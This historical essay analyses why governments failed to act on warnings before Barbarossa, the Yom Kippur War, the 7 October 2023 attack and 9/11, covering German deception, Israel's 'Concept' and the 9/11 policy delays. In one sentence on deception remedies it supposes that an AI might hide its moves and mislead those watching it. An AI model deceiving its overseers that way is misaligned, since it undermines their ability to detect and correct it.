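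The generals had similar reasons for caution. Stalin had purged the army as well as the party of people likely to speak against him. Zhukov and others later said they had objected to his policy, but Hill suspects they exaggerated how much and for how long. He finds it unclear how persistently anyone raised the warnings with Stalin in the last weeks before the invasion.

Stalin's unchecked power therefore shortened the delay in acting on a warning but lengthened the delay in accepting it. Nobody could block him from ordering an alert within hours, but hardly anyone dared to contradict him, so he could go on being wrong for weeks. A government in which ministers argue is slower to decide, but more likely to include somebody who takes the warning seriously.

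But fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Starshina's reports reached Stalin with their meaning intact. Steury concludes that the intelligence departments served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring them. This is hard to reconcile fully with Steury's account of Golikov, but he is surely right that Stalin had seen enough undoctored material to be worried.

### A single convincing explanation

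Germany could not hide an invasion force of this size, so it supplied a false reason for it. Hitler had given up any serious idea of invading Britain by mid-September 1940, but he kept the plan alive as a cover story. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, a study of surprise and deception in war, traces how his staff built it up during 1941:

- On 3 February a directive told the armed forces to camouflage the eastern build-up for as long as possible, and after that to explain it as training for the invasion of Britain.
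- In March the head of military intelligence, Admiral Canaris, had his officers spread reports abroad that Germany was preparing to strike Britain and that its relations with Moscow were improving.
- On 24 April the army's commander, Field Marshal Brauchitsch, ordered Operation Shark, a show of military activity from Scandinavia to Brittany.
- On 12 May the high command issued a directive for a second phase, which proposed presenting the coming airborne invasion of Crete as a rehearsal for Britain.
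- On 5 June the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, told his own senior staff that the invasion of Britain was imminent and set them to work on it.
- On 13 June Goebbels published an article hinting that Britain would meet the fate of Crete within two months. As soon as foreign correspondents had their copies he withdrew the edition, so that it looked like a leak.

Hitler may have personally taken part in the deception. Murphy's book reprints two letters from Hitler to Stalin, taken from published Russian sources. In them, Hitler says he moved his troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal preparations for a landing in Britain, and he promises, "on my honor as a head of state", not to attack. Steury finds the letters difficult to dismiss but acknowledges that some may question their authenticity.

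A second false story, in case Stalin saw the troops as a threat to him, was that Germany would not attack without first issuing an ultimatum. Stalin expected this, and German deception encouraged him to think so. The story was consistent with the evidence, because Hitler would also mass his army on the border if he meant to get grain or territory by intimidation. Each new division therefore made both blackmail and war look more likely. The story also made waiting seem safe, because Stalin could expect to have time to negotiate or mobilise after an ultimatum came.

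Whaley argued that this was how Germany achieved surprise. *Book Reviews*, a review of his *Codeword BARBAROSSA*, contrasts his explanation with that of Nikita Khrushchev, who blamed Stalin's refusal to heed the warnings he received. Whaley's view also differs from the idea that surprise happens because noise drowns out the signals. He wrote that the ultimatum story removed ambiguity and left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong" (quoted in Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, 1980).

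Daniel and Herbig turned this into a general distinction between two kinds of deception. The more common kind increases ambiguity. Before the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British threatened several other plausible targets and twice postponed invasions they never intended to carry out, and German testimony suggests that the defenders were confused about both the place and the time. A confused commander may wait for better information or spread his forces thinly to cover every possibility. The other kind, misleading deception, makes one wrong answer so attractive that the victim stakes everything on it. Daniel and Herbig think it rarely works in a pure form, since prudent commanders prepare for other contingencies, and they consider Barbarossa an unusually strong example.

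The two kinds of deception call for different remedies. Better information helps a commander who is confused, but one who is misled will fit it into what he already believes. This would matter against any opponent that hides its moves, possibly including an AI. Richards Heuer, another contributor to the same volume, argued that people favour their first hypothesis even when they know someone may be deceiving them. The better defence against a convincing false story is to make modest preparations in case it is wrong, which Stalin would not allow the border troops to do.

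Whaley wrote before Soviet documents were available, and some later work complicates his account. Czak found that the reports on Stalin's desk were conflicting until June. Ziemke, in *Stalin Deceived*, calls the German cover operations a "smorgasbord", which suggests that they offered several false explanations. Whaley's description therefore fits Stalin's thinking better than it fits the reports he received. It is also hard to say how much of Stalin's certainty the Germans created. He was already convinced that Hitler would not turn east before settling with Britain, and the deception gave him reasons to keep believing this.

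The British, who had no reason to fear Stalin, fell for parts of the same deception. In May 1941 the head of the British army, Sir John Dill, still argued for keeping six armoured divisions at home because of the danger of invasion. An unsigned account at Weapons and Warfare reports that many British officials also believed Hitler would issue an ultimatum to Stalin, even after decrypted German messages had shown otherwise. If so, officials could make this error without fearing Stalin, although that fear made it harder to correct in Moscow.

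### Gorodetsky and Murphy

Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion* (1998) and Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* (2005) both draw on Soviet documents but reach different conclusions about Stalin.

Gorodetsky considers Stalin's reading of events reasonable given what he feared. According to Anderson, Gorodetsky argues that the intelligence was far from clear and reinforced Stalin's "quite rational assumptions" about what Germany wanted. Stalin's distrust of Britain also had a history. *Grand Delusion* (2013), a review, lists the episodes Gorodetsky emphasises: Britain had refused a defence pact with Moscow, supported Finland against the Soviet Union and planned to bomb the oil fields at Baku. Gorodetsky sees the Soviet troops on the border as a show of force meant to deter Germany. He was partly answering the writer Viktor Suvorov, who claimed that Stalin had put them there because he was about to attack.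 But Gorodetsky blames Stalin for the sycophancy that distorted the reports.

According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *What Stalin Knew*, Murphy argues that Stalin knew virtually everything for many months before the attack. His evidence is the reports, which came from all over Europe and from Japan, and the record of how Golikov handled them. He concedes some complications, including German deception and false reports from Soviet intelligence posts in eastern Europe.

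Steury accepts Murphy's main argument but thinks Murphy treats too many reports as warnings. German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's visit to East Prussia in May 1941 were not necessarily related to an attack on the Soviet Union. This is the hindsight problem again, and it weakens any conclusion that depends on the total number of warnings.

The two books disagree mainly about the spring. If Czak is right that the intelligence picture became clear at the beginning of June, Gorodetsky is more convincing on March and April, and Murphy on the last three weeks. But even if it was reasonable to think an ultimatum more likely than an attack, that did not justify keeping the border troops unready. Only the fear of provoking Hitler could justify that, and only if he had not yet decided to attack. Gorodetsky thinks Hitler's decision to turn east was not inevitable. Anderson finds this less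 than convincing and quotes Hitler's statement, from around the time of the pact, that everything he undertook was directed against Russia. By February 1941 Hitler's staff were issuing orders to conceal the build-up.

### What an earlier alert could have done

Even if Stalin had ordered the alert as soon as Liskov's story reached him, the border troops would have gained a few hours at most, which would have changed almost nothing.

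Earlier recognition of the threat would have helped, but how much depends on the kind of preparation. In a day or two, commanders could have dispersed their aircraft, moved their men out of barracks and put guards or explosives on the bridges. Soviet forces lost heavily on the first morning because they had done none of this, clearly because the threat was recognized too late.

The army's deeper weaknesses would have taken much longer to fix. Hill, drawing on the historian David Glantz, describes mechanised units that were badly under strength and short of fuel and ammunition. The border fortifications relied on reservists the government had not called up. The mobilisation plan assigned 6.5 million men to the west, but only about 2.9 million were there by 22 June. Stalin reckoned that the army could not meet the Germans as equals until 1943. An alert at the end of April would have fixed only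 some of these problems, and one at the beginning of June could not have fixed much.

Czak thinks that even if Stalin had believed the June warnings, it was probably too late to react without Germany noticing. But secrecy was essential only if Stalin still hoped to avoid war. If he had accepted that Germany would attack regardless, he would have had much less to lose by preparing openly.

The choice of response also mattered. Soviet doctrine favoured the offensive, and the army stood too far forward, with a second line that could not support the first. German forces encircled hundreds of thousands of men near the border. Hill suggests that the second line's distance from the front may have saved it from encirclement. If Stalin had become alarmed in May and rushed more divisions to the frontier, he might have lost them too. The pre-emptive strike his generals proposed might have gone no better.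 Hill compares it to the Soviet offensive near Kharkov in May 1942, which arguably helped the Germans.

Historians also disagree about whether the high command had a workable defensive plan. Kipp, in *Barbarossa, Soviet Covering Forces and the Initial Period of War*, describes the heated reaction to Bryan Fugate's claim that it did. Without such a plan, an earlier alert would have helped less, because the generals would have had to devise a defence in the few weeks it gave them.

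Gorodetsky doubts that Stalin had any safe alternative, and writes that a pre-emptive strike would at best have softened the German blow. Anderson replies that Stalin had more room for manoeuvre, since he had caused some of his difficulties with Britain himself, for example by demanding that London recognise his annexation of the Baltic states. Hill's estimate is the most useful for judging what an alert could have achieved. He thinks that a defensive deployment at proper readiness, even with only part of the available forces, would probably have let far more Soviet troops wear down the German army in the first weeks. An alert alone would have achieved less, because the defensive deployment required a different strategy, which Stalin would have had to choose well before June.

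## Israel, surprised in 1973 and again in 2023

At about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since the 1967 war, and Syrian tanks drove into the Golan Heights. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, crossed into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Between the two attacks, Israel had investigated why its intelligence officers misjudged the evidence in 1973 and had reorganised their work to prevent a repetition. The 2023 attack is therefore one test of whether reform can stop an institution from disbelieving warnings.

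### The Concept

After the 1973 war the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission (1974) traced the surprise largely to an assumption that Israeli officers called "the conception" and English writers usually call the Concept. The assumption was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

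The Concept began as a sensible inference. Israel had destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, and it had good intelligence that President Anwar Sadat wanted long-range aircraft and missiles from the Soviet Union before he fought again. Late in 1972 Sadat decided to fight without them. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, explains that Israeli intelligence thought Egypt would not start a war it could not win, and did not imagine that Sadat might want only to trap Israel in a costly war and force it to negotiate over Sinai.

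Military intelligence assumed that Syria would not attack if Egypt was not ready, so it explained the Syrian troops on the Golan as a defensive deployment. It explained the Egyptian forces as an exercise like earlier ones, although neither country had ever massed forces on this scale at the front. Egypt was holding an exercise as cover for the attack, and few of its own men knew this. *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, a Jerusalem Post article that draws on the commission's declassified records, reports that more than 93% of officers were still unaware of the plan two days before the attack.

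Major-General Eliyahu Zeira, the head of military intelligence, declined to use extra means of collection that might have revealed more. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning just before the war that Syria would attack. On Friday 5 October Zeira's branch began to have doubts, but it still rated the probability of war as low.

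Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that the Concept was a flexible working assumption of a kind every intelligence service needs, not a dogma. Senior officers could think outside it. In December 1972, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, the chief of staff described a simultaneous Egyptian and Syrian attack as "a low probability, but it is a possibility". But a working assumption is useful only if some evidence would count against it, and by October 1973 analysts did not treat even an unprecedented build-up on two fronts as evidence against the Concept.

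### The May alert and the last morning

In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, Lieutenant-General David Elazar, disagreed, and the army went on a raised alert, code-named Blue-White, into August. It hurried new units into service and moved equipment forward, at considerable expense. No attack came. Historians disagree about whether Sadat had postponed an attack or was bluffing, but either way Zeira seemed to have been right, and his opinion carried more weight in the autumn. The money was not all wasted, since some of the units and equipment were available in October.

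The warning that overturned the Concept came from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president and one of Israel's best sources. On the night of 5 October he met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him that war would start the next day. According to a document in the Israel State Archives, a source reported on the eve of the war that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and would play no part in the attack. Israel had expected Egypt to wait for these missiles before going to war. The source added that the Egyptians were surprised by Israel's lack of response and could not tell whether Israel was confident or ignorant.

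At about 4:30 a.m. on 6 October Zeira told the army that the enemy would attack at 6 p.m. Israel relied on reservists for most of its strength, and its plans assumed roughly 48 hours' notice to call them up. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, met at about 6 a.m. Elazar wanted a general mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike on Syria, while Dayan wanted a much smaller call-up and feared that the world would blame Israel for starting the war. They took the dispute to the prime minister, Golda Meir, at about 8 a.m. Soon after 9 a.m. she authorised a large mobilisation and refused the air strike, mainly to keep American support. The attack came at 2 p.m., four hours earlier than Zeira had said.

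Nobody at these meetings still doubted that war was coming, so the delay was decision latency. It took up nearly half of the nine and a half hours left before the war began.

### What Agranat blamed, and the reforms

The commission published its interim report on 1 April 1974. Besides the Concept, it blamed Zeira's promise to the army that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up. The army had built its defence plans on that promise and had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

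It also thought that Elazar need not have waited for intelligence to revise its assessment. Given the size of the enemy forces, he should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The Hawaiian commanders failed to meet a similar standard in 1941, when the evidence justified readiness but not a prediction.

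The commission recommended removing Elazar and, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, four intelligence officers including Zeira. It decided that Dayan had acted reasonably on the advice he received, and it praised Meir for mobilising quickly.

The Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 failure, criticised the system in which only the army's intelligence branch evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff and the cabinet received a single assessment. The government later strengthened research in the Mossad and the foreign ministry. Military intelligence set up a small review department, often known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its staff act as devil's advocates, using the evidence behind an accepted assessment to make the best case for a contrary one. They can send their case to the head of the branch without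 the approval of the analysts they are criticising.

### Jericho Wall

Israel had Hamas's plan for a mass invasion, which the army called "Jericho Wall", years before Hamas carried it out. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence found an early, conceptual version in 2018 and obtained a detailed one in May 2022. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes the detailed version as about 40 pages long. It gave no date, but called for a rocket barrage, drones to disable cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing the fence at 60 points on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider.

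Some officers took Hamas's invasion plan seriously. Hanauer and Connell recount that in July 2022 the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, briefed senior commanders on the plan and called such an invasion the gravest threat their forces faced. But the division also described the plan as a "compass", meaning that Hamas knew where it wanted to go but had not got there. The operations directorate discussed the plan twice that year and changed nothing. Ynet reports that in Southern Command's most extreme scenario, a few dozen attackers crossed the border at six to eight points.

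On 6 July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, wrote to colleagues that Hamas commandos had rehearsed taking over a kibbutz and a military base. She argued that the exercise matched Jericho Wall, a Hamas attack plan, and that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out. A colonel in the Gaza Division praised her analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and concluded, "let's wait patiently". She replied with a reminder of 1973, and several colleagues supported her.

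Her July emails did not say that war was imminent, and she did not dispute the general view that Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, did not want one. The warnings grew more urgent in September. On the 19th, Unit 8200 issued a dossier on Hamas's training for a large-scale invasion. According to Fabian's *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer*, an analyst known as V., apparently the same woman, then wrote that "the sword is coming". She thought there was probably too little time to prevent an attack and asked the officers to plan to limit the damage. Amidror, the division's intelligence officer, answered that her scenario was "completely imaginary". The two accounts describe very similar replies but date them to different months and give the officer different ranks, so it is unclear whether there were two dismissals or one.

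A human source in Gaza also told the domestic security agency, Shin Bet, to expect an attack in the week after Yom Kippur. His handlers' superiors assumed that more evidence would follow if the warning was true, and they did not pass it on to more senior officials.

### The night of 6 to 7 October

About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would give them reliable phones inside Israel. The chief of staff, Lieutenant-General Herzi Halevi, discussed the activations by telephone with Southern Command and Shin Bet. Hamas had activated such cards in earlier exercises, so the officials decided this was probably another exercise, agreed to return to it later and left the forces on the border as they were.

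Neither Halevi nor the head of the operations division, Major-General Shlomi Binder, had heard of Jericho Wall. Binder learned of the unusual activity only at 2:30 a.m., according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. The offices of the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the defence minister received word during the night, but their military secretaries did not wake either man. The attack began at 6:29 a.m. The army counted some 5,500 infiltrators and 114 breaches in the fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*.

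The exercise explanation was plausible because it had been right on every earlier occasion, just as the American guess about Japan's missing carriers had been right twice before December 1941. The men on the call did not know about Hamas's invasion plan. An officer who knew that Hamas had written and rehearsed one might have interpreted the SIM cards differently, although officers in the Gaza Division did know and still expected calm.

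### The inquiries

The Israeli army published its main inquiries in February 2025 and judged the surprise and collapse of 2023 worse than those of 1973, according to Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet's inquiry, published days later, found that the agency had heard of the attack plan as early as 2018 but had not considered it a realistic threat.

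In November 2025 a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and identified six main causes. Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that they included a mistaken perception of Hamas and a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall. The army then dismissed several officers, including Amidror, and assigned another retired general, Roni Numa, to find out what had happened to the Jericho Wall plan. In 2026 Numa said, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," according to Israel National News. The newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported his panel's preliminary view that the army had enough information but misread it, and that the belief that Hamas was deterred persisted under three chiefs of staff. A former head of one of the inquiry teams complained that the panel had published nothing ten months after its appointment,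 according to the Hebrew news site Srugim.

On 4 October 2026 the army declared its investigations complete. According to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026), the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate and praised her "intellectual courage".

None of these inquiries could examine the politicians. Hanauer and Connell blame civilian leaders for moving intelligence resources away from Gaza. They also repeat reports that Egypt's intelligence chief had warned Netanyahu personally, which Netanyahu's office denied. Netanyahu resisted a state commission like the one Agranat led. On 25 November 2026, after an election that gave his opponents a majority, the Knesset voted 65 to 50 to advance a bill for one, though Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Knesset advances bill to create Oct. 7 inquiry commission* (2026) notes that the bill needs three more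 votes. The explanations so far therefore come largely from the army, the press and outside researchers.

### Why reform did not prevent it

The most likely explanation is that Israel had a new Concept. Officials believed that Hamas could not mount a large invasion and would not want to, because it was governing Gaza and benefiting from work permits and Gulf money. As in 1973, the belief had two parts, and officials used each part to dismiss evidence against the other. When V. showed that Hamas was practising an invasion, officers replied that it could not carry one out. When a border analysis in late September reported weekly drills by six Hamas battalions, the division's intelligence officer pointed to the economic benefits of calm and concluded that Hamas would keep the peace.

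The Agranat Commission recommended that more than one body evaluate the evidence. That helps only if the bodies start from different assumptions. Michael Milshtein, a former head of Palestinian affairs in military intelligence, told Politico that top military and intelligence chiefs and politicians across the spectrum shared the same assumption before the 2023 attack. Hanauer and Connell add that the Mossad and Shin Bet contributed little analysis of threats from Gaza, so military intelligence was again nearly the only evaluator.

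Formal devil's advocacy did not help either. Hanauer and Connell find that Israel had few credible ways to challenge established assumptions, half a century after it had created a department for that purpose. In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to question whether Hamas was deterred. Ynet reports that at the end of September they largely endorsed the prevailing view that it was. Their further conclusions were due in November.

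V., by contrast, dissented without being assigned to, and her argument got no further than mid-ranking officers. A single confident assessment had reached the top unopposed in 1973, whereas in 2023 there was opposition but the chief of staff did not hear of it. The reforms may have prevented other surprises in the fifty years between, so this one failure does not show that they were useless. But they evidently did not ensure that a correct dissent would reach someone with authority, let alone convince him.

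Others attribute the 2023 failure more to Israel's reliance on its border fence. Israel had spent about $1.5 billion on a barrier with sensors and remote-controlled guns, which Hamas quickly disabled. Even if the sensors had worked perfectly, they would have given only minutes of notice. Confidence in technology also reduced the intelligence that might have come earlier. Unit 8200 cut its coverage of Gaza in 2021, including at night and on weekends, and stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios. Numa said he was shocked that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic. Reliance on technology explains why there was less evidence in the last days, but not why officers rejected the evidence they had.

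There were also too few troops, and those on the border had not prepared for an invasion. *IDF probe* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes an inquiry into the Paga outpost, where 18 people died. The soldiers there had never drilled for a large-scale assault, and they lacked equipment and prepared defences. For Zamir, the army chief, the main lesson is that the army must be larger and ready for a surprise war. He has a point, because a strong garrison helps even when nobody believes a warning. But army chiefs also have reason to prefer a diagnosis that calls for a bigger army.

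The three explanations conflict less than they appear to. Commanders kept the garrison small because they thought Hamas was deterred and the fence would hold. The fence in 2023, like Zeira's promise in 1973, allowed the army to keep fewer troops in place than it would need if its assessment was wrong.

### Would speed have helped?

In neither case is there one obvious date on which the evidence became adequate, so the test needs several.

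| Possible date of adequate evidence | Time left | What immediate belief would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1973, start of the last week | 6 days | An orderly call-up |
| 5 October 1973, morning | About 30 hours | A call-up well under way |
| 6 October 1973, 4:30 a.m. | 9½ hours | The hurried call-up that took place |
| 6 July 2023, first email | 3 months | More troops, training and surveillance |
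| 19 September 2023, dossier | 18 days | Reinforcement and a higher alert |
| 7 October 2023, SIM cards | About 6 hours | An alert for the forces already there |

If Meir had decided at 4:30 a.m., the reserves would still have been late for the start of the war. The four or five hours saved might have mattered on the Golan, where Syrian tanks broke through that night before many reserves had arrived. They would have mattered less in Sinai, which was much farther away. The commission also found that the regular tanks near the canal were not in their best positions when the attack came and that their commander had received no clear orders, so the last morning's failure was partly one of implementation. Accepting the threat on Friday morning would have gained about 20 hours, more than a faster decision could have saved. Late recognition of the threat was therefore the main constraint in 1973,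 although the argument over mobilisation delayed the response somewhat further.

Faster decisions would have achieved nothing in 2023, because until the attack the senior officers had not accepted that there was anything to decide beyond whether to keep watching. Believing the threat earlier would have helped. Israeli officials told the New York Times privately that major reinforcements in the south could have blunted the attack or possibly prevented it, and 18 days before the attack there was still ample time to send them. Even six hours would have been enough to wake and arm the soldiers, put aircraft on alert, and perhaps evacuate the music festival near the border, though the Paga inquiry suggests that the soldiers would still have fought badly prepared.

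The July warning is harder to judge because it gave no date, so acting on it would have required Israel to keep a larger force on the border indefinitely. Investigators have since concluded that Hamas came close to launching the plan at least twice in the previous two years, and Israel did not notice either time. If the army had reinforced the border in September, Hamas might have waited again, and V.'s warning would have looked like a false alarm, as the one in May 1973 did.

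## The attacks of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men from al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died.

From 1998 onwards, senior American officials heard that al-Qaeda meant to kill Americans in large numbers, and in the summer of 2001 they heard it almost daily. A few junior staff in different agencies knew details of the plot itself, including the name of one future hijacker, which the CIA learned twenty months before the attack. Nobody connected the two kinds of warning in time.

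### The threat in general

In December 1998, four months after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote a memo declaring "We are at war" and asking that no resources or people be spared. The memo had little effect, according to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 2004 report by the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, thought the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and that Tenet was addressing everybody else.

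The intelligence agencies never produced a joint assessment of how dangerous al-Qaeda was. Their last national estimate on terrorism before the attacks, in 1997, mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and al-Qaeda in none. Before September 2001 al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, including 17 sailors who died when suicide bombers attacked the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in October 2000. An official who knew all this could still see al-Qaeda as an especially nasty version of a familiar terrorist threat.

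Reports of coming attacks surged in the spring of 2001. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* recounts that the President's Daily Brief, a short set of articles the CIA gave the president each morning, carried more than 40 items related to bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September. On 28 June Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that the signs of an attack had "reached a crescendo".

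Most of the reports that specified a location named one abroad, and the government acted quickly there. The Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, the embassy in Yemen closed, and operations to disrupt al-Qaeda cells involved 20 countries. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether bin Laden was merely testing American reactions, but his doubts did not stop these measures.

Officials did much less at home. On 5 July Clarke met representatives of the domestic agencies, who came away believing they could not send advisories to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could pass on but never received one. Two weeks later the acting head of the FBI told his field offices to have evidence teams ready in case of an attack, but did not ask them to look for a plot.

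President George W. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on 6 August with an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item on bin Laden or al-Qaeda that year and the first about an attack in the United States. Much of its information was old, including material from bin Laden's television interviews of 1997 and 1998. But the analysts also wrote that the FBI had noticed suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings and was running about 70 investigations related to bin Laden.

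Bush later described the item as historical and said he had found the 70 investigations heartening. No meeting followed. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody in the White House checked what it was based on. Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, a study of the CIA and FBI before the attacks, adds that the suspicious activity in New York was Yemeni tourists taking photographs. The analysts also left out the most useful facts the government had about the plot.

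The August brief is weak evidence that Bush ignored a warning of these attacks, because it gave no date, target or method. But it was a reasonable strategic warning, and the obvious response, asking the FBI what it was doing, would have taken little effort. Responsible Statecraft (2021) calls the intelligence work on bin Laden a strategic success and the inability to uncover the plot a tactical failure. That is fair to the analysts, but their warning led to very little preparation in the United States.

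### The 222 days

On 25 January 2001, five days after Bush took office, Clarke wrote to Rice that "we urgently need" a review of al-Qaeda by the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group on national security. The committee first met on al-Qaeda on 4 September, 222 days later and a week before the attacks.

The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* describes the delay in approving a policy on al-Qaeda. Rice wanted Clarke's proposals to go first to the cabinet members' deputies. The deputies met informally on 7 March, before the Senate had confirmed some of them, and in full on 30 April. They decided to make al-Qaeda part of a wider policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan. Rice's staff circulated a draft presidential directive on 7 June. Clarke testified that the matter was ready for the cabinet members in July, but that their calendar was full and many of them were away in August. The cabinet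 members approved the directive on 4 September with little discussion.

One view is that officials had accepted the threat but were slow to decide on a response. The draft directive aimed to eliminate al-Qaeda as a threat to the United States. The administration had proposed a 27 per cent increase in the CIA's counterterrorism funding, and Bush had complained that he was tired of "swatting at flies". A CIA manager responsible for the bin Laden unit told the Commission that Rice "got it" but that the policy process did not follow through quickly enough. Clarke's own testimony, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Bush Administration's First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified* (2005), supports this view. He said that going through the deputies slowed things "enormously, by months", and that the measures under consideration in September were the ones he had recommended in January.

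Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, defended the pace. They thought the Clinton administration's policies had lost momentum and that no strategy would work without Pakistan. Hadley said they had moved as fast as they could.

The other view is that senior officials had never accepted al-Qaeda as urgent. The principals met often in those months on Russia, the Persian Gulf and the Middle East, and they discussed Iraq and Sudan without waiting for a regional review. Budget guidance issued by the Justice Department in May gave priority to gun crime, drugs and civil rights and did not mention counterterrorism. On 10 September the attorney general, John Ashcroft, rejected the FBI's appeal for more counterterrorism money. The Commission concluded that both Bill Clinton and Bush understood that bin Laden was dangerous, but not how many people he might kill or how soon. "At some level that is hard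 to define," it wrote, the threat "had not yet become compelling".

The dispute is hard to settle because Clarke's request was itself about whether to recognize the threat. He wanted the principals to decide whether al-Qaeda was "a first order threat" or a modest worry that "chicken little" alarmists had exaggerated. He was still asking on the day they met, when he wrote to Rice, "Is al Qida a big deal?"

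If recognition ends when officials request options, it had ended by 29 May, when Rice asked for a range of ways to attack bin Laden's organisation. But officials can agree that a threat exists and still disagree about its size, which determines whether it can wait. The administration probably accepted that al-Qaeda was a serious threat but not an urgent one, and then worked at the normal speed of a policy review. Counting all 222 days as decision latency gives the highest figure the record allows for the Bush administration.

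The government as a whole had taken longer. Slade Gorton, a member of the Commission, pointed out that aid to the Northern Alliance, the Afghan force fighting bin Laden's Taliban hosts, had been on the agenda for two and a half years without any action.

### The plot

In late 1999 the NSA learned that several al-Qaeda operatives would travel to Kuala Lumpur in early January. The CIA identified one of them as Khalid al-Mihdhar and discovered that he had a US visa. On 8 January 2000 he flew to Bangkok with Nawaf al-Hazmi, and the watchers lost them. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit did not know this and kept telling his bosses that the surveillance was continuing. On 15 January the two men landed in Los Angeles.

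The CIA did not ask the State Department to put either man on its watchlist, which would have alerted consulates and border posts. Mihdhar left the United States in June 2000, got a second visa a year later and flew to New York on 4 July 2001. The two names went onto the list on 24 August 2001 according to the Commission, or 23 August according to Zegart.

Other facts about the plot lay in other offices.

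| Date | Who knew | What they knew | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | CIA | Mihdhar had a US visa | FBI |
| March 2000 | CIA | Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | FBI |
| January 2001 | CIA | A leader of the *Cole* bombing was at the Kuala Lumpur meeting | The FBI's *Cole* investigators |
| July 2001 | An FBI agent in Phoenix | Many people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona | FBI managers, the CIA |
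| August 2001 | FBI agents in Minneapolis, Tenet | An Islamic extremist with little flying experience had been learning to fly a Boeing 747 | The acting head of the FBI, the White House |

On 11 June 2001 a CIA analyst who knew about the visa and about Hazmi's flight met the FBI's *Cole* investigators in New York. A colleague showed the investigators photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why the pictures had been taken. The analyst did not volunteer what he knew, and later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. An FBI analyst in the room held back NSA reports because of restrictions on sharing them with criminal investigators. Mihdhar got his new visa two days later.

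An FBI analyst on loan to the CIA made the connection. A colleague had a hunch about the old cables, so she reread them in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood what it meant. The next day the immigration service told her that Mihdhar had entered the country in July.

The search that followed was feeble. FBI headquarters sent its New York office a request on 28 August and marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. The office assigned it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. One of the *Cole* investigators asked to join the search, and when a headquarters analyst refused, he wrote back that "someday someone will die". She had refused because she misunderstood the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases.

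In July the Phoenix agent sent FBI headquarters a memo with a theory that bin Laden was sending students to American flight schools. The agent recommended that the FBI compile a list of the schools, contact them and seek visa information on applicants. No headquarters manager saw the memo before the attacks. The agent was worried mainly about bombs on aircraft, so the memo was less of a missed clue than its reputation suggests. The Commission thinks that prompt action on the memo would not have uncovered the plot but might have made the FBI take its next lead more seriously.

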